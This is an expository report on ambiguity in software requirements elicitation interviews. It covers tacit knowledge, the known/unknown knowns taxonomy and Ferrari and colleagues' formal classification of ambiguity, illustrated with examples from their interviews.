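# Ambiguity as a signal of tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation

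## The usual view of ambiguity in requirements, and the dissent from it

A requirement is a statement of something a planned system must do or a condition it must meet. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with discovering, recording and updating requirements. Requirements elicitation is the work of discovering them, by talking to people and consulting other sources, before anyone writes them down. A stakeholder is anyone whose needs or decisions affect the system. The stakeholders in a hospital's booking system, for instance, include patients, receptionists, doctors and managers.

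Interviews are the most common way to elicit requirements, ahead of methods such as workshops and prototypes, according to *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016). In an interview, an analyst normally questions a customer, the person who wants the system, to learn the requirements. The customer need not know anything about software. In the interviews that Ferrari and colleagues arranged for their research, the customers included a physician, an art historian and a real-estate appraiser as well as software engineers.

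In the least structured kind of interview, the customer describes the idea freely, and the analyst asks for more whenever something sounds new. Meanwhile, the analyst builds a mental picture of what the system is for, which requirements the customer has already stated, how the customer's field works, and roughly how the system might be built. Each new remark has to fit that picture. After the interviews, the analyst writes up the results in a software requirements specification, usually in ordinary language. Programmers build from the specification, testers check the product against it, and the development contract often includes it. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) note in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity for engineers and lawyers, that the engineers who wrote a specification have often moved on to other projects by the time programmers interpret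 it. Readers of a specification therefore often can't ask the writer what a phrase meant, as a listener could in an interview.

### Ambiguity as a defect

Requirements engineers have mostly studied ambiguity in finished documents, where they treat it as a fault. The strictest test, in the IEEE 830 recommended practice for specifications, is that a specification is unambiguous if and only if each of its requirements has a single interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that no specification could pass, because someone will always understand the text differently, just as a program always has another bug. They would settle for a document that enough of the implementers, customers and users understand well enough to produce a system that mostly does what people expect.

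The handbook reproduces a looser definition than IEEE 830's, from Harwell and colleagues, who consider a requirement unambiguous if different users with similar backgrounds would interpret it in the same way. An example is the requirement that "the size of vector-based inputs and outputs shall be defined". Grammatically, "vector-based" can describe the inputs alone or both the inputs and the outputs, so the sentence fails the IEEE test. Readers tend to apply the word to both, and if they all do, the sentence passes Harwell's test. The looser definition also covers a lack of detail, which one can judge only by trying the requirement on actual readers, because it depends on what they assume without thinking.

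Similar readers can agree on the wrong meaning. Berry and colleagues retell a case from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in which a requirement called for shutting off the pumps if the water level stayed above 100 metres for more than 4 seconds. "Level" could mean the mean, the median, the root mean square or the minimum over those seconds. The software engineers didn't notice the ambiguity and assumed the minimum. With large, rapid waves in the tank, the water can then be dangerously high without triggering the shut-off, because each trough dips below the limit. Berry and colleagues admit that they had made the same assumption, as nothing in the text mentioned waves. A panel of software engineers would probably have judged the requirement unambiguous under Harwell's definition.

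The handbook calls what happened there unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Don Gause, a writer on requirements whom the handbook cites, ranks it among the five most important sources of requirements failure. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) likewise warn that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it, which can lead to disastrous failures. Engineers have responded with style guides, restricted forms of English and programs that search specifications for risky words. The view of ambiguity as a defect is still current in industry. *Characterizing Requirements Smells* (2024) lists ambiguity among the "smells" of a bad specification, faults that can lead to delays, rework and dissatisfied customers. Practitioners at the defence company MBDA Italy who took part in the study rated it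 among the most severe.

### What a wrong reading costs

Much of the case for removing ambiguity early rests on a rule about the cost of fixing errors. In Berry and colleagues' version, an error costs about ten times as much to fix during coding as during specification, and about two hundred times as much after deployment. A misread sentence that one question could have corrected during the interview can later require changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation, because other work has been built on it.

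The rule's numbers are less well supported than its reasoning. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the rule to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works, which drew on large systems of the 1970s. They then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find it. Issues that arose in requirements work took a median of 13 minutes to resolve at requirements review and 24 minutes at system test, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only one increase in median time was significant, and it was threefold.

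That result has limits that matter for misread requirements. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method built on frequent reviews and careful logging, and most were short projects with small teams. About a quarter of the logged fixes were simple changes to documentation, which are very different from rebuilding a feature after a requirement was misread. The records also stop at delivery, so they can't be used to test the two-hundredfold figure, although Menzies and colleagues point out that the older studies reported steep rises well before that stage. It is fair to conclude that the penalty for a late correction varies with the project and that nobody should quote a fixed multiplier.

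There is also little direct evidence that ambiguity makes projects fail. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (2010) examined a data processing system that took about 21 person-years to develop from a highly ambiguous requirements document. An analysis of the root causes of selected major problems traced only one failure to ambiguous requirements, although the outside development team had to put substantial effort into clarifying what the document meant. This was only one project, but Ribeiro's University of Waterloo thesis, *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, describes a similar pattern in the wider research. Repeated inspections and discussions seem to resolve much of the ambiguity in a specification. The kinds that readers resolve unconsciously are likely to remain, because nobody realizes they need discussing.

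### Ambiguity and vagueness

In *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues (2019) call text ambiguous only if it has several distinct, well-defined meanings, so that resolving the ambiguity means choosing one. Imprecise wording does not always meet this definition. An instruction to use the small display format "for up to 12 aircraft" does, because it could include or exclude the case of exactly 12 aircraft, and the programmer has to know which.

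A demand for a "fast response time" is vague. No sharp boundary separates fast from slow, so a system meets the requirement to a degree, and there are no distinct readings to choose between. Engineers often replace such a phrase with a measurable figure, though Berry and colleagues remark that an arbitrary number can leave doubt about whether it captures what the customer cared about.

Vagueness and ambiguity mix in conversation. Gervasi and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a system to sketch the floor plan of an apartment during a viewing, and who asked, "Can I do adjustments later?" Taken alone, "later" has one vague meaning, any time afterwards. The analyst needed something more definite and thought the customer might want either to correct the system's errors on the spot or to rearrange the plan after leaving the apartment. The customer meant the latter, but the vague wording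 had become ambiguous to the analyst. Partly for this reason, researchers who study interviews use "ambiguity" more broadly, to cover any gap between what the customer meant and what the analyst understood, including cases where the analyst understood nothing.

### The dissent

Some engineers doubted the defect view long before anyone studied ambiguity in interviews. Joseph Goguen, one of the earlier writers whom Berry and colleagues cite, argued that the looseness of natural language lets requirements evolve gradually, without forcing early decisions on trade-offs that still need exploring. Mullery observed that requirements never stop changing, so a team that insists on removing every ambiguity makes each later change more laborious. Both were arguing for tolerating ambiguity for a time, while Gause came closer to treating it as useful when he said that conflict is good because it exposes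 problems with the requirements.

This report follows a line of work that began with Gervasi and Zowghi (2010). Their short paper, *On the Role of Ambiguity in RE*, appeared in the same conference proceedings as the data processing case study. They called it simplistic to regard ambiguity only as a defect to avoid at all costs, and proposed classifying it more finely by its cause and its effect on development.

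Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2015), in *Ambiguity as a Resource to Disclose Tacit Knowledge*, moved the question from documents to interviews. After observing conversations between customers and an analyst, they concluded that an ambiguity is often a resource for discovering tacit knowledge, meaning relevant knowledge that the customer has but does not pass on. Their longer 2016 paper added interviews with experts from fields outside computing, bringing the total to 34. They call it a vision paper and warn readers not to take its figures as empirical confirmation.

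In 2019, Gervasi and Zowghi brought the two strands together by joining Ferrari and Spoletini to revise and extend the 2010 paper for a volume of essays in honour of Gnesi. Gervasi and colleagues hold that ambiguity can be useful both in elicitation and in the written requirements. The core of the dissent thus comes from five researchers who have repeatedly written together. Their ideas are consistent, but the agreement between their papers is not independent confirmation.

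### Three claims

The dissent contains three claims, and each needs its own support.

The *signal claim* is that an ambiguity noticed in elicitation tends to indicate unstated knowledge. One of the customers whom Ferrari and colleagues interviewed wanted an app that would show the walls of a room in a new colour, "taking light into account". The analyst did not understand the phrase and asked about it. The customer wanted to preserve the shades that different lighting casts on a wall, a requirement the analyst had not understood until then. The signal claim holds if such cases are common among the ambiguities that analysts notice, so observation can count for or against it.

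The *exploration claim* is that the analyst should ask about such an ambiguity and follow it up before replacing it with precise wording. It depends on the signal claim, but that claim alone doesn't justify it. Customers have limited time and patience, and a question about one phrase takes the place of a question about something else. If most ambiguities led only to a choice between two known readings, a quick clarification would be enough.

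The *retention claim* is that some ambiguity may rightly stay in the written requirements, for instance when a customer writes "within a month" and does not care about the exact number of days. It is the only one of the three claims that concerns finished documents, and the only one that conflicts with IEEE 830. An engineer can accept both the signal and exploration claims and still insist that every requirement in the specification have a single meaning.

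Ferrari and colleagues, who studied interviews, take a position much like that engineer's. They accept that ambiguity is dangerous in requirements documents, and they never advise the analyst to leave one unresolved. They call ambiguity a "conversational picklock", but it reveals tacit knowledge only when the analyst brings it into the open. If the analyst misreads an ambiguity without noticing, it reveals nothing unless a later remark happens to expose the mistake. They therefore recommend that the analyst note ambiguous terms while the customer is talking, ask about them once the customer has finished, and summarise the conversation back to the customer. In their interviews, these summaries exposed several wrong readings.

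Berry and colleagues, who hold the usual view, also tell analysts to paraphrase what customers say so that customers can spot their own ambiguities. The two views differ on what the analyst should do after the customer clarifies. In the floor plan example, an analyst whose aim is a clean document would stop after learning that "later" means "after leaving the apartment". Under the exploration claim, the analyst would go on to ask what the customer plans to do with the plan at home.

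## Tacit knowledge: what goes unsaid and what cannot be said

An analyst who keeps asking questions after a customer has clarified a phrase is looking for tacit knowledge. Requirements engineers borrowed that term from philosophy and broadened its meaning. It originally meant what people know but cannot put into words, so interviews are a poor way to find it.

### Polanyi and Collins

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is a familiar face, which we can pick out among a thousand others without being able to explain how. Another is cycling, where riders make a complex pattern of muscular movements to stay upright, yet may have no idea what those movements are, or a completely mistaken one. Asking a cyclist how to balance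 could therefore produce a wrong answer as easily as no answer, and an analyst who can't ride would not recognize that the answer was wrong.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is, in a passage quoted in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (Kiesling, 2010). *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from becoming explicit. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people happen to deal with one another, as when someone keeps a secret or doesn't realise that a listener lacks a fact. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's balance, depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the understanding that lets a cyclist ride safely in traffic. According to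 the review *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), Collins locates this last kind in society itself and sees individuals as parasites on it.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, Collins calls relational tacit knowledge the key to separating the three kinds. It is also the most promising kind for an interviewer, because nothing in the knowledge itself prevents a person from stating it.

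### The meaning in requirements engineering

The requirements engineers' definition covers any relevant knowledge that a customer doesn't pass on, for whatever reason. *Unknown Knowns: Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2011), the abstract for a conference panel, gives four possible reasons. Customers may withhold knowledge for personal advantage, leave it out by accident because they don't see its value, try to share it but fail to find the words, or not realise that they have it. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Knowns and Unknowns* that most such withholding is probably unintentional.

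This broad definition makes practical sense because an analyst who lacks a fact will write the same faulty requirement whether the customer hid it, forgot it or couldn't express it. But the definition doesn't distinguish knowledge that the analyst could get by asking one question from knowledge that can't be drawn out by questioning at all.

Ferrari and colleagues make the notion more exact with a framework that Gervasi and ten co-authors published in 2013. It describes communication through predicates, which are properties that a piece of information either has or lacks. The information can be a fact, a belief, a wish, a rule or a procedure. Four predicates matter here:

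- *Relevant*: the information bears on the system or project under discussion.
- *Accessible*: a particular person can use the information in reasoning, acting or making decisions. The same information can be accessible to the customer and inaccessible to the analyst.
- *Expressible*: the customer can express the information through a given stretch of speech.
- *Articulated*: the customer has actually expressed it there.

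Knowing how to balance a bicycle is accessible to a cyclist under these definitions, since the cyclist can act on it, even though it is not expressible. Ferrari and colleagues then define tacit knowledge as follows, where c is the customer, a is the analyst, "∧" means "and" and "¬" means "not":

```
tacit(k*) = relevant(k*) ∧ accessible_c(k*) ∧ ¬expressible_c(k*)
            ∧ articulated_c(k) ∧ ¬accessible_a(k*)
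```

Knowledge k* is tacit if it matters to the project and the customer has it, but the customer's words can't convey it properly or completely. The customer instead says something else, k, which the customer links to k*, and the analyst can't work out k* from what was said. In one case, an art historian wanted a system to help attribute paintings to artists. He said he used the "connoisseurship method", which was k. The procedure behind the name, in which he judged a painting's style and themes against the artist's earlier work, was k*. The analyst did not know the term and had to ask.

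Whether knowledge counts as expressible depends on how much speech the predicates cover. Gervasi and colleagues applied them to a whole interview, while Ferrari and colleagues apply them to a single fragment. Over the whole interview, the art historian's procedure was expressible, because he could explain it when the analyst asked. It was tacit only relative to the two words he had used first. "Not expressible" in the formula can therefore mean only that one phrase was inadequate, whereas Polanyi meant that no phrase would be enough.

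Such a broad notion of tacit knowledge makes it easier to satisfy the claim that ambiguities tend to indicate unstated knowledge. Another customer wanted a website where citizens could suggest laws to parliament, with a dashboard showing what was going on "in specific areas". The analyst couldn't tell whether these were regions or topics, and the customer said regions. Ferrari and colleagues count this as a case where ambiguity helped uncover tacit knowledge. It fits their definition, but so would almost any successful clarification. A high rate of disclosure would be more impressive if analysts learned something beyond the meaning of the phrase they asked about.

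### Knowns and unknowns

Researchers also sort requirements knowledge into four classes: known knowns, known unknowns, unknown unknowns and unknown knowns. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the first three terms at a 2002 press briefing, and requirements engineers added the fourth. Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, traces the full set back to the philosopher Ann Kerwin's 1993 account of ignorance.

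A *known known* is relevant information that the customer has passed to the analyst. A *known unknown* is information that the customer has not expressed but that the analyst knows or suspects they have. One customer interviewed by Ferrari and colleagues worked in public administration and wanted a web platform for monitoring EU-funded projects. The analyst didn't know how the customer currently monitored them but could be sure that the customer knew, so the analyst knew what to ask.

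An *unknown known* is information that the customer could in principle express but does not pass on, and that the analyst does not suspect exists. Researchers in the field equate this class with tacit knowledge. The art historian knew that archives called photo libraries held pictures of paintings, and that many of the pictures he cared about existed only on paper, but he didn't think this mattered to the system. The analyst assumed that the pictures were digital and asked whether they were in .jpg or .tiff format. The art historian first checked whether the information was important, then explained that no digital archive existed. The analyst had not noticed any ambiguity, and the fact emerged by chance from a routine technical question based on a false assumption.

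An *unknown unknown* is relevant information that neither participant in an interview has. In one interview about a smart elevator, the participants discussed many of its functions and safety features but not how it would be certified, because neither was aware of the issue at the time. The rules for certifying elevators were available elsewhere, so the remedy was to find a document or another stakeholder. Asking the same customer more questions would at best have revealed that the information was missing.

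A known unknown differs from an unknown known only in the analyst's awareness. Once an analyst suspects that a customer knows something more, the information changes from an unknown known to a known unknown, even though the customer has not yet said anything new. If ambiguity does signal tacit knowledge, noticing an ambiguity can cause this change.

Papers define known unknowns differently. Sporsem and colleagues define them as gaps that developers know they have in their knowledge. They allow that users may be unaware of the missing information or may have forgotten it, so the customer may be unable to supply it. Ferrari and colleagues' definition is more useful for interviews because it separates what the customer could answer from what they could not.

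### Which techniques reach which class

Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, surveyed elicitation techniques and judged how well each suits known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. Besides interviews, observation and workshops, they considered protocols, in which experts typically talk through a task as they do it, and scenarios, which are concrete stories of how people would use a system. In most of their assessments, they state what success depends on.

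| Technique | Known unknowns | Unknown knowns | Unknown unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | The plan | Open-ended questions | Open-ended questions and sample size |
| Observation | Duration and planned context | Chance discovery | Duration and context |
| Workshops | The plan and the participants | Limited potential | Limited potential |
| Protocols and dialogues | The plan and the codes used in analysis | Limited potential | Limited potential |
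| Scenarios | The plan and the range of the sample | Chance discovery | Size and diversity of the sample |
| Prototypes | Variations in the design | Limited potential | Limited potential |

All six techniques can reach known unknowns if the analyst plans well. For unknown knowns, open-ended interview questions are the only method the analyst can control, since observation and scenarios depend on luck. Sutcliffe and Sawyer still recommend observation for uncovering tacit knowledge, and they conclude that there is no "silver bullet" for unknown unknowns. They treat ambiguity in the usual way, as a recognised problem of elicitation and a particular weakness of interviews.

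The table records expert judgement and contains no success rates, and measurements are scarce. A later paper, *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018), cites a review of elicitation studies that found no technique better than semi-structured interviews, in which the analyst prepares some questions and improvises others. The paper adds that the evidence in those studies was limited.

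Sporsem and colleagues studied a project that shows what workshops and tests can miss. DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, was replacing the software used by its roughly 1,000 surveyors. The developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, then tested designs with them over video calls every two or three months. The researchers interviewed developers and surveyors and joined seven surveyors at work, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers with them. They spent more than 80 hours observing.

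The researchers found that surveyors relied on "gut feeling" and made many decisions as they worked. Surveyors preferred to telephone colleagues about a problem and ignored the chat function that the developers had designed for this. They spent much of their day dealing with people on board, which was essential to a successful survey but hard to record in software. When surveyors described their job in conversation, they simplified it and made it sound more orderly than it was.

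This is good evidence that the developers' methods missed important facts, but weaker evidence that the developers could not have learned them by asking. Surveyors can surely say they prefer the telephone if asked. The workshop focused on what the existing software lacked, and developers sometimes filled gaps with their own assumptions instead of asking. Gut feeling is a better candidate for something surveyors can't fully explain.

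### What a question can reach

Analysts who explore ambiguity cannot draw out truly tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, however skilfully they ask. How much this weakens the case for exploring ambiguity depends on how often customers leave things unsaid because they cannot put them into words. Customers also leave things unsaid for other reasons, and questions help much more with some of these than with others.

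Some knowledge seems too obvious to the customer to mention, as with the paper photographs. Customers can state it easily, and even a clumsy question may bring it out. The hard part for the analyst is realising that there is something to ask about. A noticed ambiguity would be most valuable here, but Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that it can't help when the customer says nothing connected with the missing fact, and that analysts then need other strategies.

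A customer who deliberately withholds knowledge could put it into words but has a reason not to. A department head might keep quiet about a step in a process because automating it would lead to staff cuts in the department. If an analyst asks about a suspiciously vague description of that process, the answer may be just as vague. In such cases the analyst needs the customer's trust or a second source with different interests.

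The objection is strongest for knowledge that is hard to put into words. Sutcliffe and colleagues describe several structured methods for interviewing experts, such as asking them to sort cards bearing the concepts of their field, but say that none is guaranteed to bring out truly tacit knowledge. Such knowledge often shows in what experts do, so a skilled observer can notice an action and then ask the expert the reason for it.

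Zappavigna (2007), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, disputes the assumption that people can't articulate tacit knowledge. She argues that Polanyi's slogan rests on a weak model of language, because speakers unknowingly express what they know through grammatical patterns. Her thesis develops and pilots an interview method that targets those patterns. A follower of Polanyi could reply that anything an interviewer extracts this way was merely hidden, not inexpressible. The argument still matters to analysts, who can't tell in advance which unstated knowledge a customer is able to express. If the wording of a remark carries traces of what the speaker left out, it is reasonable to try a question before concluding that the customer can't answer it.

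Analysts also don't always need the tacit knowledge itself. Someone designing a navigation device for bicycles has to know that riders can't look away from the traffic for long, which any cyclist can say, but doesn't need a theory of balance. DNV's developers needed to know that surveyors followed their gut feeling, so that the software wouldn't force them through a fixed sequence of steps, but they didn't need to reproduce the feeling. When the system has to do the expert's job, knowledge that the expert can't put into words is a more serious problem. The art historian could describe the steps of connoisseurship, but a program that attributed paintings on its own might need an eye for style that he couldn't describe.

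In other cases the customer has not yet formed the knowledge, so it is not strictly tacit. One of Ferrari and colleagues' customers wanted a device that would count a swimmer's strokes per lap. The analyst realised that laps could vary in length and that the device would need some way to determine it. The customer then specified that, in a pool, the device should detect when the swimmer changes direction. Ferrari and colleagues class this requirement as an unknown unknown because it emerged only during the exchange. A question can thus help a customer decide what they want, though the answer is a new decision and may change later.

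Questioning experts cannot elicit knowledge that nobody in their field has. Sutcliffe and colleagues worked on software to detect early signs of dementia from records of people's computer use. They asked specialists in clinical and cognitive neuroscience how particular changes in behaviour related to the disease, hoping to build the answers into the software. The specialists agreed on some signs, such as opening a series of wrong folders before finding a document, but much of what the team wanted to know was unknown to them too, so the team obtained only a partial model. Sutcliffe and colleagues doubt that consulting more specialists would have helped greatly. They concluded that in such fields engineers have to establish the missing knowledge by building prototypes and testing them repeatedly.

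## Ambiguity as a gap between speaker and listener

In the interviews that Ferrari and colleagues arranged, the analyst often realised that something was missing because a remark puzzled him, though someone else might have found it clear. Ferrari, who played the analyst in every interview, explains in slides that he and Spoletini began the interviews to collect examples of ambiguity that depends on context. He found 232 fragments of speech ambiguous, and the pair realised they needed a new way to classify them.

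Berry and colleagues' handbook sorts ambiguities by their linguistic cause, such as a word with two senses or a sentence with two possible grammatical structures, while the 2016 framework sorts them by their effect on the listener. The two schemes are compatible, since a word with two senses may leave one listener undecided while another immediately assumes the wrong sense.

### Interpretation and acceptance

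The framework divides understanding into two steps. The analyst first gives a fragment of speech a meaning (*interpretation*), then checks that meaning against their current picture of the project (*acceptance*). If both steps succeed, the analyst has *accessed* the information.

An analyst fails to interpret what a customer says when the customer uses an unfamiliar technical term or too vague a phrase, or says too much at once. A physician described his idea for diagnostic software in a single tangled sentence about various diseases, skin symptoms and "systemic" diseases, and the analyst could not understand it. The analyst first had to learn that a systemic disease affects the whole body, and then established that the program should take a list of symptoms, including general ones such as fever, and return the most likely disease.

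Acceptance involves four checks, one for each part of the analyst's picture:

- *Goals* (G), or what the system is for. A customer who wanted to know how long the next bus would take also asked to see where the bus was. The analyst understood the request but saw no purpose in it. The customer wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because in heavy traffic he might travel another way.
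- *Requirements* (R), or what the customer has already asked for. A customer who had asked for windscreen wipers with "tap control" later said he didn't want to use his hands. He had meant making a tapping sound with his voice.
- *Domain knowledge* (D), or how the customer's field works.
- *Specification* (S), or the rough design in the analyst's head. The swimmer's request for strokes per lap failed this check, because the analyst's design had no way to determine the length of a lap.

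Domain knowledge itself has three parts. The first is the goals people in the field pursue, which may be wider than the system's. A program that helps a doctor diagnose a disease serves the goal of treating patients, but it doesn't choose the medicine. When a real-estate appraiser told the analyst that she looked at rents for neighbouring properties as well as sale prices, he didn't understand why the rents mattered. He thought she only estimated what a property would sell for, until she explained that she also assessed how much income it could bring in.

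The second part is the field's rules, both regulations and ordinary business practice. A mechanical engineer said he asked sellers for an offer whenever he needed a component, and the analyst inferred that he asked for one component at a time. The engineer then mentioned that the price depended on the number of components, which didn't fit the inferred rule.

The third part is a view of how the rules work in practice. A hospital statistician explained that patients find the telephone number for booking a check-up on the hospital's website. The analyst tried to imagine a patient doing this and couldn't see how the patient would know which hospital's website to visit. It turned out that the patient's doctor names the hospital.

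A single failed check is enough to block access. In the notation of the framework, where a is the analyst and k is the information:

```
accessible_a(k)   = interpretable_a(k) ∧ acceptable_a(k)

acceptable_a(k)   = acceptable_a,G(k) ∧ acceptable_a,R(k)
                    ∧ acceptable_a,D(k) ∧ acceptable_a,S(k)

acceptable_a,D(k) = acceptable_a,D-goals(k) ∧ acceptable_a,D-rules(k)
                    ∧ acceptable_a,D-application(k)
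```

Ferrari and colleagues describe acceptance mainly as a test of consistency, but some of their examples contain no contradiction. In one, the analyst saw no reason to want both a bus's position and its arrival time, though knowing one is compatible with knowing the other. *Using Argumentation to Explain Ambiguity in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, published a year later by Elrakaiby, Ferrari and colleagues, separates two grounds for rejecting a correct reading. A requirement that a train stop within 5 metres of detecting an obstacle is *inconsistent* with an analyst's knowledge that a train at full speed needs hundreds of metres. A requirement that the train's onboard system communicate over TCP/IP, a standard network protocol, conflicts with nothing but is *insufficient* because it doesn't name the device at the other end.

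Elrakaiby and colleagues also proposed a more precise model of the analyst's picture. It consists of statements, motivations for why a statement holds, and realisations of how it could work in practice. A new remark can "attack" something already in the picture. For example, a ban on laser devices attacks a plan to measure speed with one. They developed and checked the model on the same 77 interview fragments, so its fit to them is only weak evidence that it would suit other conversations.

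### The formal definition

Suppose that a customer says something and means k by it, and let k′ be anything else that the analyst might take the words to mean. The predicates "articulated" and "accessible" come from the earlier framework that Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, set out, while "interpretable" and "acceptable" are new. With "∨" standing for "or", the definition is:

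```
ambiguous(k) = articulated_c(k) ∧ ¬articulated_c(k′)
               ∧ (¬accessible_a(k) ∨ interpretable_a(k′))
```

In words, the customer expressed only k, and the analyst either failed to access k or could read the fragment as k′. Because the customer must have expressed only k, the definition excludes deliberate double meanings. For example, a negotiator who chooses a phrase because each side can read it in its own way has expressed both readings.

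Ferrari and colleagues explain "interpretable" somewhat loosely, to mean that the analyst can give the words at least one meaning, correct or incorrect. Their classification works only if interpretable(k) means that the analyst finds the intended meaning, and interpretable(k′) means that the analyst finds a particular wrong one. Otherwise the two predicates would always be true or false together.

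On that reading, an analyst can't accept a meaning without first finding it, so each meaning has three possible states: the analyst doesn't find it, finds it but can't accept it, or finds it and accepts it. Three states for k and three for k′ give nine cases.

| | Analyst finds no wrong meaning | Analyst finds a wrong meaning but can't accept it | Analyst finds a wrong meaning and accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
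| **Doesn't find the intended meaning** | Interpretation unclarity | Detected incorrect disambiguation | Undetected incorrect disambiguation |
| **Finds the intended meaning but can't accept it** | Acceptance unclarity | Detected incorrect disambiguation | Undetected incorrect disambiguation |
| **Finds the intended meaning and accepts it** | No ambiguity | Correct disambiguation | Multiple understanding |

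The formula is false for only one combination, in which the analyst accepts the intended meaning and finds no other. The other eight reduce to six cases because Ferrari and colleagues ignore whether the analyst also thought of the right meaning in both kinds of incorrect disambiguation. This distinction matters somewhat in practice, because an analyst who dismissed the right meaning as implausible may recover it quickly when something goes wrong, whereas one who never thought of it has to learn it from the customer.

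### Cases from the interviews

The art historian's "connoisseurship method" is an interpretation unclarity because the analyst could not give the term any meaning, right or wrong. Another art historian would presumably have understood it at once. If the term has one established meaning, a requirement containing it could still pass the IEEE 830 test.

One acceptance unclarity came from a customer who wanted a system to tell people which bin to put packaging in. The customer said that people who fail to recycle an item won't be fined if the municipality never marked it as recyclable. In the analyst's experience, nobody was fined for recycling badly. The remark would be literally true even if there were no fines, but it conflicted with his experience by implying that other mistakes do bring fines. After some discussion, he learned that the bins in the customer's municipality are inside condominiums,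 and that the municipality fines residents who don't recycle properly.

Most people would call the analyst's reaction surprise rather than ambiguity. It also doesn't fit Ferrari and colleagues' informal definition of ambiguity, which requires the analyst to give the words a different meaning from the intended one. Their formal definition does cover it, because it includes every failure to access k, even the rejection of a correct reading. This breadth makes the claim that ambiguity tends to indicate unstated knowledge nearly true by definition when an analyst rejects a correct reading because of a false belief about the field, since that analyst must lack some fact.

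The analyst could read "areas", on the dashboard for members of parliament, as either regions or topics. Both readings were acceptable and nothing in his understanding of the project favoured either, which makes this a case of multiple understanding. The same customer said that the application should be "connected to a social network", which could mean building a network into it or linking it to existing ones. When the analyst asked which, the customer said both. Ferrari and colleagues fit this exchange into their scheme by treating "both" as the intended meaning and "one or the other" as the mistaken one. This assumes that the customer had both in mind from the start, but a customer who had never considered the question could have given the same answer on hearing two attractive options.

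Whether analysts come to suspect a wrong interpretation depends on how well it fits the context. One customer wanted a fitness game with a character that grows as the player exercises, and said players should ideally be able to choose what type of character to "create". The analyst thought she meant selecting a character at the start of the game, but he couldn't see the purpose of that, so he asked whether the player chooses the character. She replied that the player can't, but can become a particular one. By "create" she had meant "become", since she wanted the character to change according to the type of training. This is a detected incorrect disambiguation, because the analyst settled on a wrong meaning but then questioned it.

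Another customer wanted an automatic baby swing and asked for "something that can change", because novelty in the movement relaxed her daughter. The analyst assumed that she wanted the frequency of the swinging to change. This made sense to him, so he did not ask what she meant, and his error was an undetected incorrect disambiguation. Later, when they discussed the controls, she described choosing sequences of movement, three in one direction and two in another. This conflicted with his interpretation, and further discussion showed that she wanted the direction to change.

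The analyst misunderstood "tap control" for the windscreen wipers in the same way. In both interviews, his mistaken reading became part of his picture of the requirements, and a later remark that he understood correctly did not fit that picture. The acceptance unclarity in the later remark exposed the earlier misreading. If the conversation about the swing had never reached the controls, the analyst could have written the wrong requirement into the specification.

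All of these labels depend on what the customer meant, so the analyst can't reliably apply them while listening. When one customer asked for the position of the bus and another talked about creating a character, the analyst had an interpretation each time but couldn't see the point of it. His interpretation was right for the first customer and wrong for the second, which he learned only by asking. The difference hardly matters during an interview, because a question is the right response in both cases. A wrong interpretation that fits the context is more dangerous, because the analyst can't tell it from a correct one.

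### When correct understanding counts as ambiguity

When a listener disambiguates correctly, the conversation continues without trouble, so Ferrari and colleagues couldn't capture any instances in their interviews. They illustrate it with someone who says "I went to the bank to open an account". The listener correctly takes "bank" to mean a financial institution, because the other reading, the side of a river, makes no practical sense. The sentence still counts as ambiguous under the formula because another meaning was available.

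This result is awkward because many everyday words have a second dictionary sense, so a definition meant to describe misunderstandings also covers much of successful conversation. Ferrari and colleagues raise the problem themselves but deny that it undermines their theory. They consider the boundary between plain understanding and correct disambiguation blurry, and they want the definition to reflect the idea that ambiguity arises whenever people speak, even if they seldom notice it. They add that natural language processing researchers use "disambiguation" as a synonym for understanding.

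The table suggests a further defence of the broad definition. A listener who finds two meanings and keeps the right one does the same thing as a listener who keeps the wrong one, and both feel that they have understood. Anyone who wants to explain misunderstandings therefore has reason to describe the successful cases in the same terms. But the broad definition is useless as a guide to what an analyst should ask about, because it would justify a question about almost every sentence.

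Ferrari and colleagues therefore offer a stricter definition, which they use in the rest of their paper. It adds a condition that excludes correct disambiguation:

```
ambiguous-strict(k) = articulated_c(k) ∧ ¬articulated_c(k′)
                      ∧ (¬accessible_a(k) ∨ interpretable_a(k′))
                      ∧ ¬(accessible_a(k) ∧ interpretable_a(k′)
                          ∧ ¬acceptable_a(k′))
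```

The formula is longer than it needs to be. If the analyst failed to access k, the last condition holds automatically. If the analyst did access k, the last two conditions together require a k′ that is both interpretable and acceptable, which is to say accessible. The definition therefore simplifies to:

```
ambiguous-strict(k) = articulated_c(k) ∧ ¬articulated_c(k′)
                      ∧ (¬accessible_a(k) ∨ accessible_a(k′))
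```

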